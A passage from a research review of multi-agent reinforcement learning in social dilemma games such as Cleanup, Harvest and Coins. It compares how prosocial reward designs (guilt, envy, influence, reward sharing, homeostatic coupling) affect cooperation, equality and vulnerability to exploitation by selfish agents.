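Selfish agents do badly in Cleanup in all these studies, which use several learning algorithms. This agreement is less informative than it looks, since researchers use the game because selfish agents struggle in it.

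Selfish agents also fail partly because they have difficulty learning. In Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues' selfish agents ate their apples at step 46 on average in 1,000-step episodes. Merely rescaling each agent's own reward moved that average to step 108 and raised collective return, so selfishness didn't cause all of the original failure.

The studies also agree that information about others helps less than a motive to use it for their benefit. Jaques and colleagues let some agents see everyone's actions, even those of agents outside their field of view, but gave them no influence reward. This helped a little, and adding the reward helped considerably more. Training agents to predict one another's actions gave a similar result. In Yoshida and Man's experiments, seeing a partner's need made no difference without coupling.

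The evidence from Cleanup and Harvest is stronger because a selfish agent in those games can use what it sees of others to find apples or avoid crowded patches. In Yoshida and Man's experiments, by contrast, the givers had almost nothing to gain from knowing their partner's energy.

Kong and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which agents have the motive but poor information. They replaced LASE's predictions of other agents' actions with the assumption that every action was equally likely. Collective return fell only slightly, although agents in Cleanup gave away about 46% of their reward instead of 35%. Better information made the giving more selective, as seeing the partner's energy did for coupled givers.

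No motive gives the best results in every game. This is the best-supported point of agreement because it holds within single studies, where the algorithm and the experimenters stay the same. In Kong and colleagues' study, agents trained to maximise the group's total reward had the highest returns in Cleanup and two other games but did worse than LASE in a Stag Hunt.

In that version, an agent leaves the game as soon as it catches something, so it misses its share of what the others catch later. Agents trained on the group's reward therefore have a reason to delay hunting until the last few steps, when they may no longer find a partner for the stag. The same objective doesn't cause this delay in Cleanup, where agents stay until the end.

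A result from Escape Room, the game in which some agents must lose reward to open a door for others, fits Hughes and colleagues' claim that guilt suits public goods. Mohamed and colleagues' inequity-averse agents reached the highest possible total reward there with a guilt strength of 1 and no envy. However, the result doesn't fit one of the explanations for the claim. In Hughes and colleagues' short-term diagram, guilt sustains cooperation only after several agents have begun to cooperate, but selfish agents in Escape Room never learned to pull the lever.

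### Equality

Studies of reward weights in Cleanup largely agree that outcomes were unequal. Jaques and colleagues found that some agents got nothing. In Mohamed and colleagues' benevolent groups, the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. In Kong and colleagues' groups trained on total reward, two of the four agents got all the apples. The equality score was 0.496, just below the 0.5 that the formula gives when two of four agents split everything evenly.

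LASE scored 0.802 in the same game, but in the run Kong and colleagues describe in detail, one agent did all the cleaning and ate nothing. If only apples counted, a group of four with one such agent could score at most 0.75, so the published figure almost certainly includes the gifts the other three agents gave the cleaner. The other studies count only extrinsic reward, and by that measure the cleaner in LASE also earns nothing.

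Gifts should count if the reward stands for money, because a paid cleaner isn't poor, but not if it stands for food, because a transfer between two learning signals doesn't feed the cleaner.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Besides collective return, Mohamed and colleagues report Nash welfare, which is based on the geometric mean of the agents' returns. It equals the average return when all agents get the same return and falls sharply when any agent gets close to nothing. To handle zero and negative returns, they count negative returns as zero, add 1 to each return before taking the mean, and subtract 1 afterwards.

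In Cleanup, the benevolent agents that saw true rewards averaged 306 each, but their Nash welfare was only 70. Inequity-averse agents that estimated others' rewards and future income averaged 271, with a Nash welfare of 270. A designer who wants every agent to eat would therefore choose inequity aversion, even though benevolence yields more apples.

High Nash welfare in Harvest is not evidence of cooperation, because agents with no social motive scored higher than benevolent ones. Nash welfare was 6 for the benevolent group, 30 for the selfish group and 42 for selfish agents with a rescaled reward, the highest of any group. The selfish agents shared a small harvest almost equally, while nearly all the extra apples in the benevolent group went to one agent.

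Jaques and colleagues multiplied collective return by equality and found that groups with the influence reward still scored higher than groups without it. They had no equivalent score for inequity aversion, the motive designed to make incomes equal.

### How many agents need the motive

Guilt needed most of the group in Cleanup, while one envious agent was enough in Harvest. Basic influence worked best with one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest. Inequity aversion therefore called for more motivated agents in Cleanup and influence called for more in Harvest, so the number can't depend on the game alone.

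The results depend partly on how a motive affects the rest of the group. A guilty agent changes its own behaviour, but a selfish agent can keep eating the apples that the guilty agent makes possible. An envious agent with a beam penalises others for over-harvesting. An influencer can change what the others know. In Cleanup, for example, a single agent that signals where the apples are can help everyone nearby.

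The figures for influence are weaker evidence than those for inequity aversion. Hughes and colleagues deliberately varied how many agents were inequity-averse, while Jaques and colleagues included the number of influencers in a search over many settings. With a different weight on influence, a different number of influencers might have worked best.

In Mohamed and colleagues' Cleanup, inequity aversion based on true rewards became less effective as the group grew. They suggest that each agent in a larger group has more others it can fall behind, and that true rewards make every gap more visible. A result for two agents may therefore not hold for seven, even if all seven have the motive.

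### Punishment

In Harvest, Hughes and colleagues found that fines from a single envious agent helped groups, while Mohamed and colleagues' inequity-averse groups averaged −1,935. The 95% interval around that average is ±4,576, so the average alone doesn't show that these groups did worse than selfish ones.

An average and interval of this size suggest that one run went far worse than the others. If seven of the eight groups had ended near zero and the eighth had lost about 15,500, the average and interval would match the published values. To lose that much, a group would have to receive about 300 fines per episode.

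The other runs also failed. Nash welfare, which ignores the size of any loss, was only 0.2 ± 0.1 for the inequity-averse groups, compared with 30 for the selfish groups, so almost no agent can have ended with more than an apple or two. Most groups probably failed because they stopped harvesting, while the large negative average came from one group that kept firing.

The two studies report contradictory results for inequity aversion in Harvest, but they don't isolate punishment as the reason. Training one envious agent among six selfish ones in the later version would show whether the number of punishers explains the difference.

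Agents seem able to cooperate in Cleanup without punishment. Hughes and colleagues' guilty agents did so without relying on fines, and Kong and colleagues' agents did so in a version with no beam. Without the beam, envious agents can't fine anyone, so Kong and colleagues' comparison couldn't test the policing that Hughes and colleagues saw in Harvest.

### Homeostatic coupling in the standard games

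None of these comparisons includes homeostatic coupling. Yoshida and Man did not test it in Cleanup or Harvest and mention sequential social dilemmas only as future work.

The homeostatic empathy tasks lack much of what creates the dilemma in sequential social dilemmas. In food sharing and the corridor, the giver can fail to help. But the partner makes no choices that could help or harm the giver, so it cannot take advantage of a giver that helps.

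The two-dimensional field comes closer, because either agent may need rescuing and either can refuse to help. An agent that accepted help and never gave any would avoid the trips. But both agents share one network, so training can't produce a selfish agent alongside a helpful one. The field also has no common resource that agents must maintain, like the river, or avoid depleting, like the orchard, so an agent could free-ride by refusing to return help but not by using a public good that others provide.

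Adding a partner's drive to the reward would not be enough to move coupling into Harvest, because agents with a set point need only a limited number of apples. At the rates used in the corridor, an agent needs about 30 items in 1,000 steps, so five agents would need about 150 apples per episode. That is less than a third of what Jaques and colleagues' selfish groups earned in Harvest. Agents that stop eating when full might therefore leave the orchard intact even without coupling.

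A fair test would therefore need a faster burn rate, so that the agents' combined needs put the orchard at risk. It would also need a control group of homeostatic agents without coupling, because only the difference between the two groups would measure what coupling adds. For both groups, average drive or the drive of the hungriest agent would be a better measure than collective return, which rewards eating beyond the set point.

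In Cleanup, someone has to clean no matter how little the agents eat, and the drive formula suggests how a coupled group might differ from one with ordinary reward weights. Suppose a cleaner's energy has fallen to −0.6, and it could provide one apple each for two partners at −0.1 by cleaning a little longer. At w = 0.5, those two meals are worth a total of 0.01 to the cleaner, while eating an apple of its own is worth 0.11, so it would stop cleaning and eat.

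With a reward weight of 0.85 on apples eaten by others, the same cleaner would gain 1.7 from its partners' two apples but only 1 from eating one itself, so it would keep cleaning. Coupled agents might therefore avoid the permanent split between eaters and cleaners, if they can learn that cleaning now feeds others later. Much of that benefit would come from the set point, so the experiment would also need agents that weight one another's apples but value each additional apple less.

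## Which motives resist exploitation

In most experiments so far, every agent in a group had the same motive, so no agent was there to exploit it. Exploitation requires a mixed group, in which a co-player gains from an agent's prosocial motive and gives nothing back. A motive that raises the return of a uniform group can leave an agent with no return when its partners lack that motive.

### The exploitation test

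Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, ran such a test in Coins, a game in which two players collect coins of two colours on a 5-by-5 grid. A player gets a reward of 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. They trained some agents on their own reward and others on the sum of both players' rewards, a reward weight of η = 1. The selfish agents learned to grab every coin, and the others learned to leave their partner's coins alone. They then stopped the learning and paired these agents with each other and with two conditional strategies, tit-for-tat and Grim. The table gives average returns.

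| Agent | With its own kind | Against a selfish agent | Selfish agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Summed rewards | 68 | −56 | 109 |
| Tit-for-tat | 63 | −14 | 32 |
| Grim | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Their safety score is an agent's return against a defector minus the return a defector would get in its place. The agent trained on summed rewards scores −58. An agent can lose reward without anyone gaining, for instance through fines, so the last column is needed to check for exploitation. It shows the selfish agent's return rising from 2 to 109, which means that agent clearly profits from its partner's motive.

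A selfish agent gets a perfect safety score but earns almost nothing with other selfish agents. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore aims for agents that achieve high collective welfare and also stop cooperating once they have evidence that the other agent doesn't cooperate.

Unlike a fixed defector, which cheats in only one way, a selfish learner searches for any way that works. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new selfish agent against partners that no longer learned. It learned to exploit the partner that had been trained on summed rewards.

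In Cleanup, the test also needs a comparison with a selfish agent in the same position, because cleaning alone for free-riders can be in an agent's own interest. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues had a language model, GPT-6-Luna, play all five agents in a version of the game, prompting each to act as a cooperator or a defector. A defector among four cooperators earned more than it would have by cooperating too. But a lone cooperator among four defectors also earned more than a defector in a group where nobody cleaned, since no apples grow without cleaning. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* reports the same pattern in Cleanup, greed but not fear, both for people and for the learning agents of Hughes and colleagues.

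### Fixed motives against free-riders

An agent with a high reward weight keeps cooperating with a defector because the defector's gains count toward its own reward. In Coins at η = 1, the cooperator gets −56 and the defector gets 109, for a total of 53, while two defectors total only 4. The cooperator is doing well by the reward its designer gave it, so more training would not make it stop cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, a weight above 1/4 is enough to make an agent cooperate with a defector.

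Kong and colleagues found the same result in Cleanup. When they trained one agent on the group's total reward alongside three selfish learners, that agent did all the cleaning and got no apples.

Guilt is harder to judge because theory and experiment seem to disagree. In the prisoner's dilemma, a guilty agent defects against a defector, since guilt penalises an agent only for being ahead. Yet Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" because groups cooperated only when nearly every member was guilty.

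The number of players explains part of this. A guilty agent compares itself with each of the others separately. Suppose a free-rider in Cleanup has a recent income of 10, the guilty agent has 4, and three other cleaners have 1 each. The agent gets no penalty for being behind the free-rider, but it is 3 ahead of each cleaner, which lowers its reward by 2.25β per step. If it cleans more, more apples grow for those three, although the free-rider eats some of these apples too. With only two players, the agent is behind the free-rider and ahead of no one, so it has no guilt penalty to reduce by cleaning.

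Even then, a partner can exploit guilt a little by defecting some of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with β = 0.6 and no envy cooperates as long as it expects cooperation more than half the time. If its partner defects at random in 40% of rounds, the partner averages 3.8 and the guilty agent averages 1.8, whereas each would get 3 if both always cooperated.

The evidence from Cleanup does not necessarily show exploitation. If cooperation collapses when some agents are selfish, the guilty agents may have kept cleaning for free-riders, which would be exploitation, or they may have stopped cleaning, as the two-player game predicts. Separate returns for guilty and selfish agents in mixed groups would show which happened, but Hughes and colleagues plot only collective return, cleaning and equality for Cleanup.

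Envy protects an agent better, because an envious agent has no reason to give a richer defector anything and can fine it. But everyone who harvests benefits from this policing, while only the envious agent loses reward by fining others. Selfish agents that avoid it can therefore keep harvesting from the surviving orchard without helping to protect it. The envious agent also fines whoever is ahead, including an agent that got there without harming anyone.

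An agent with the influence reward is safe from a defector that ignores it, since an unresponsive partner yields no influence, but it is vulnerable to a partner that responds on purpose. Suppose a co-player turns left whenever the agent cleans and right whenever it eats. The co-player loses no reward by doing this, and the agent can now earn influence reward by cleaning. If cleaning means giving up an apple and the weight on influence is 1, the agent cleans on about 27% of steps, by the same calculation as for passing food to an immobile partner. Without the gesture, it would never clean. With a larger weight it would clean more often, but at most half the time. These results follow from the formula and still need to be tested in an experiment.

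### A coupled helper and an idle partner

Guilt, a target angle of 45° and the sympathy method of Senadeera and colleagues all make an agent less generous towards a co-player that is ahead. None of them protects the agent from a co-player that does nothing and stays poor. Homeostatic coupling has the same weakness, because an idle partner gets hungry and its hunger motivates the agent to feed it.

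A partner in the corridor may rely on a helper even though it could forage for itself. At the corridor's rates, the partner needs one item about every 33 steps. Because it has a set point, a coupled helper has no reason to deliver more than that, however large w is. Each delivery takes ten steps, so the helper spends about 30% of its time on the partner.

The cap helps less when food is scarce. Suppose the helper can find only one item every 33 steps, just enough for itself. At w = 0.5, it keeps its partner about twice as hungry as itself, so it passes on about one item in three. If both start at their set points, the helper's energy falls by 0.001 per step and the partner's by 0.002. The partner starves after about 500 steps, when the helper's energy is at −0.5. On its own, the helper would have stayed near its set point.

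In the 1970s, the economist James Buchanan called this kind of problem the Samaritan's dilemma. A helper prefers to help no matter what the recipient does, but also wants the recipient to make an effort. The recipient can count on the help, so it makes no effort.

The two hungry agents can illustrate the dilemma if the partner also has a choice. The giver is at −0.2 and can eat an item or pass it, the partner is at −0.6, and w is 0.5. The partner can now find its own item, but the effort reduces its reward by 0.1. Each cell lists the giver's reward first. That reward leaves out the partner's effort because coupling covers only energy.

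| | Partner forages | Partner waits |
|---|---|---|
| Giver passes | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.055, 0.11 |
| Giver eats | 0.085, 0.01 | 0.03, 0 |

The giver does better by passing whether the partner forages or waits, so the partner waits and the giver gets 0.055. If the giver could commit to eating, the partner would forage and the giver would get 0.085. Buchanan proposed this kind of commitment, made before the helper faces someone in need.

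In this single choice, the dilemma arises only if the partner's effort penalty is between 0.09 and 0.11. Over a long episode, it arises much more easily. A homeostatic agent gets no reward from an item until the agent is more than 0.05 below its set point, and a helper with plenty of food can keep its partner within that range. Foraging is then worse than waiting if it takes any effort. A partner that is still learning may never discover that foraging can bring reward.

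A partner can remove the cap by exaggerating its need. If the helper infers hunger from expressions, the partner's displayed hunger determines how often the helper delivers food. A partner that always looked starving would gain nothing, because the helper is rewarded for reducing the partner's estimated drive, and food would not appear to reduce it. A more effective deceiver would look satisfied after each item and hungry again ten steps later, which would take up all of the helper's time. Yoshida and Man's agents can't deceive each other this way because they can't control their expressions.

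These calculations go beyond what the experiments tested. The partners in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing and corridor tasks can't forage, and Sanyal lists passive partners among his study's limitations. The experiments can't show whether help discourages effort, because these partners have no alternative to being helped.

### Tit-for-tat and learned reciprocity

Tit-for-tat, the best-known conditional strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. In Coins, no single move amounts to cooperating, so Lerer and Peysakhovich built their version from the selfish policy and the cooperative policy, which was trained on summed rewards. The agent starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner departs from that policy, the agent simulates how the game would continue after the partner's actual action and after the cooperative one. It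 adds the difference in the partner's return to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough to make the partner lose more than the partner gained, then cooperates again.

This reduces the loss against a defector from 58 to 16. Some loss remains because the agent tries cooperating again after each punishment. But a partner now earns 65 by cooperating with it and 32 by defecting, and a selfish learner trained against it learned to cooperate.

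Grim, by contrast, switches to the selfish policy permanently as soon as the partner's action differs from the one its own cooperative policy would have chosen. It loses nothing to a defector, but it earns only 2 when paired with another Grim agent, because harmless differences between cooperative agents trigger the switch. Tit-for-tat ignores a different move that brings the partner no extra reward.

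The method needs a simulator of the game and access to both players' rewards during training. It also sits on top of the trained policies as a hand-written rule, so it isn't itself an intrinsic social reward. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put the condition into the reward instead. Their "imitators" receive

mᵢ = −(Nᵢ − Nⱼ)²

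where N measures how much an agent's recent actions have benefited others and j is a selfish learner. An imitator loses reward by being less helpful than the selfish learner, and also by being more helpful. In one version, the designer specifies N, for example as the amount of waste cleaned. In the other, the imitator learns to estimate how much the selfish learner's actions raise or lower its own expected return, then applies the same estimate to its own actions.

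In Cleanup and Harvest, groups of one selfish learner and four imitators did much better than groups of only selfish learners, with both versions of the imitator. In one Cleanup episode, the selfish learner periodically went to the river and several imitators followed. This served its own interest because the imitators would also have copied its free-riding, leaving everyone without apples. When Eccles and colleagues removed the imitators and trained copies of this learner together, cleaning and returns quickly fell, because cleaning had benefited the learner only when others imitated it.

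The learned version produced a much weaker response than the hand-designed one. On a measure of how strongly one agent's behaviour affects another's, the selfish learner's effect on imitators was 0.97 with the hand-designed version and 0.35 with the learned one, compared with 0.27 between ordinary selfish agents. In Coins, neither version matched the near-perfect cooperation that tit-for-tat had achieved.

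The imitators also outnumbered the selfish learner four to one, so the experiment doesn't show what a single imitator would do among four free-riders. The learned version works only if both agents have the same actions and payoffs, so it can't be used when one agent can give and the other has nothing to give.

### Gifts, retaliation and reputation

A LASE agent shares its reward with agents that help it, so its giving is conditional by design. When Kong and colleagues placed one with a fixed cooperator, a fixed defector and an agent that moved at random, it gave a larger share to the cooperator than to the defector. They also placed a LASE agent with three selfish learners in Cleanup. One learner began cleaning in return for gifts, which left the LASE agent free to eat apples. The group earned about as much as the group in which the agent trained on total reward did all the cleaning.

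The LASE agent avoided unrewarded work, but the other two learners still benefited from the cleaning. They ate the apples without cleaning or rewarding the cleaner, since selfish learners give no gifts. A conditional gift protects the giver from exploitation by the recipient, but it can't stop others from using the results of the work it rewards.

Language models also show conditional behaviour. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents repeatedly choose quantities, and they earn the most together if both choose 3.75. When the experimenters made one agent raise its quantity to 5.625, the other raised its own to 5. After the first dropped to 2.5, the other returned to 3.75. The paper interprets this as inequity aversion that switches on after a betrayal and off after an apology. But two purely selfish agents would also settle on 5, so the response is weak evidence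 of a wish to punish. Cooperation also faded near the end of the game, when there was no future cooperation left to protect.

All these methods require an agent to interact with the same partner for long enough to respond. In a large population, two agents may never meet again, but they can still act on each other's reputations. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) paired 500 learning agents at random for single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent saw whether its own reputation and its opponent's were good or bad, and a social norm updated reputations after every round. The agents' rewards had no social term.

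Cooperation emerged under two of the norms tested, Stern Judging and Simple Standing. Under Stern Judging, an agent earns a good reputation by cooperating with a good opponent or defecting against a bad one, and a bad reputation otherwise. Under Simple Standing, only defecting against a good opponent brings a bad reputation. Populations ended up defecting under Image Scoring, which counts every defection as bad. A likely reason is that this norm also damages the reputation of an agent that protects itself by refusing to help a defector.

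Under both successful norms, cooperation spread only after enough agents began treating good and bad opponents differently. Chiva Gil presents the results as preliminary. A central system assigned all reputations, and he leaves dishonest gossip and games such as Cleanup to future work.

### Letting evolution choose the motive

Evolution is another way to test whether a motive resists exploitation, because motives that leave agents with less reward than their co-players should die out. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) gave each of 50 agents a small network that turned all players' recent rewards into an intrinsic reward. Agents learned to play with their current motives, while a slower evolutionary process copied and mutated the motives of the agents with the highest returns. Five agents at a time played Cleanup or Harvest.

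With random groups, the evolved motives did not improve returns in Cleanup, where the baseline was 0, and improved them only moderately in Harvest, where the baseline was 400. Wang and colleagues note that these motives tend to evolve to be selfish. An agent that cleans for four strangers raises their returns more than its own, so selection favours the strangers.

Two changes led to high returns. The first was to group agents with others that had recently been about as cooperative as they were. Without the social motives, these sorted groups did no better than the baseline. The second was to give all five players in a group the same motive and have evolution select motives by the group's total return. Returns were then about as high as with sorting, even when the players were drawn at random.

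Neither sorting players nor giving them a shared motive produces a motive that resists exploitation. Sorting keeps free-riders away from cooperators, and a shared motive is one that every player in the group has. Sorting also depends on an honest record of past behaviour, and Wang and colleagues suggest that later work add noise or deception to the signals. Placing a selfish learner in one of the groups with a shared motive would show how much that motive depends on everyone having it.

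### Making coupling conditional

A designer could protect a coupled agent by reducing w when a partner fails to return help or to forage, but it is hard to tell whether the partner is unwilling or unable. In the two-dimensional field of Yoshida and Man, an agent that has just had an accident can't move, so it looks like one that refuses to forage. If the helper withdraws for more than a hundred steps, the rescue takes two items instead of one, and after two hundred steps it takes three. Under strict reciprocity, a partner that can never give anything, like the one in the food-sharing task, would get no help.

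The herding simulation by Aktipis and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since giving according to need did better than keeping accounts. But the simulated herders never asked for animals they didn't need, so the simulation didn't test whether cheats could exploit giving according to need.

Another option is for the helper to ignore its partner's hunger up to some level and respond only beyond it, like the deductible in an insurance policy. The more effort foraging takes, the higher that level must be. Suppose finding an item reduces the partner's reward by 0.02. The partner needs one every 33 steps, so foraging reduces its reward by about 0.0006 per step. When rewards are summed over a whole episode, hunger reduces the total by 0.01 times the agent's drive for each step at γ = 0.99. The partner therefore does better by foraging only if relying on help would leave its drive above about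 0.06, a shortfall of roughly 0.25.

A helper following this rule would let the partner's energy move between about −0.3 and −0.2. A partner able to forage would feed itself and stay near its set point. One that couldn't would still get an item every 33 steps, but it would always be hungry. If the helper were delayed when the partner was at its lowest point, the partner would have 233 steps left instead of about 317. If the penalty for foraging were 0.1 instead of 0.02, the helper would have to let the partner sink to about −0.6 to have the same effect.

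The ordinary coupled reward would not produce this rule, because it makes feeding worthwhile as soon as the partner is 0.05 short. The designer would have to leave the first part of the partner's shortfall out of the helper's drive, which builds Buchanan's commitment into the reward. The helper must also read the partner's energy accurately, since a partner that exaggerates its hunger can pass any threshold. The two-dimensional field would be a suitable place to test the rule, because accidents there create real need and either agent could forage for itself between accidents. For the test, one agent would have to be coupled and the other selfish, each with its own network.
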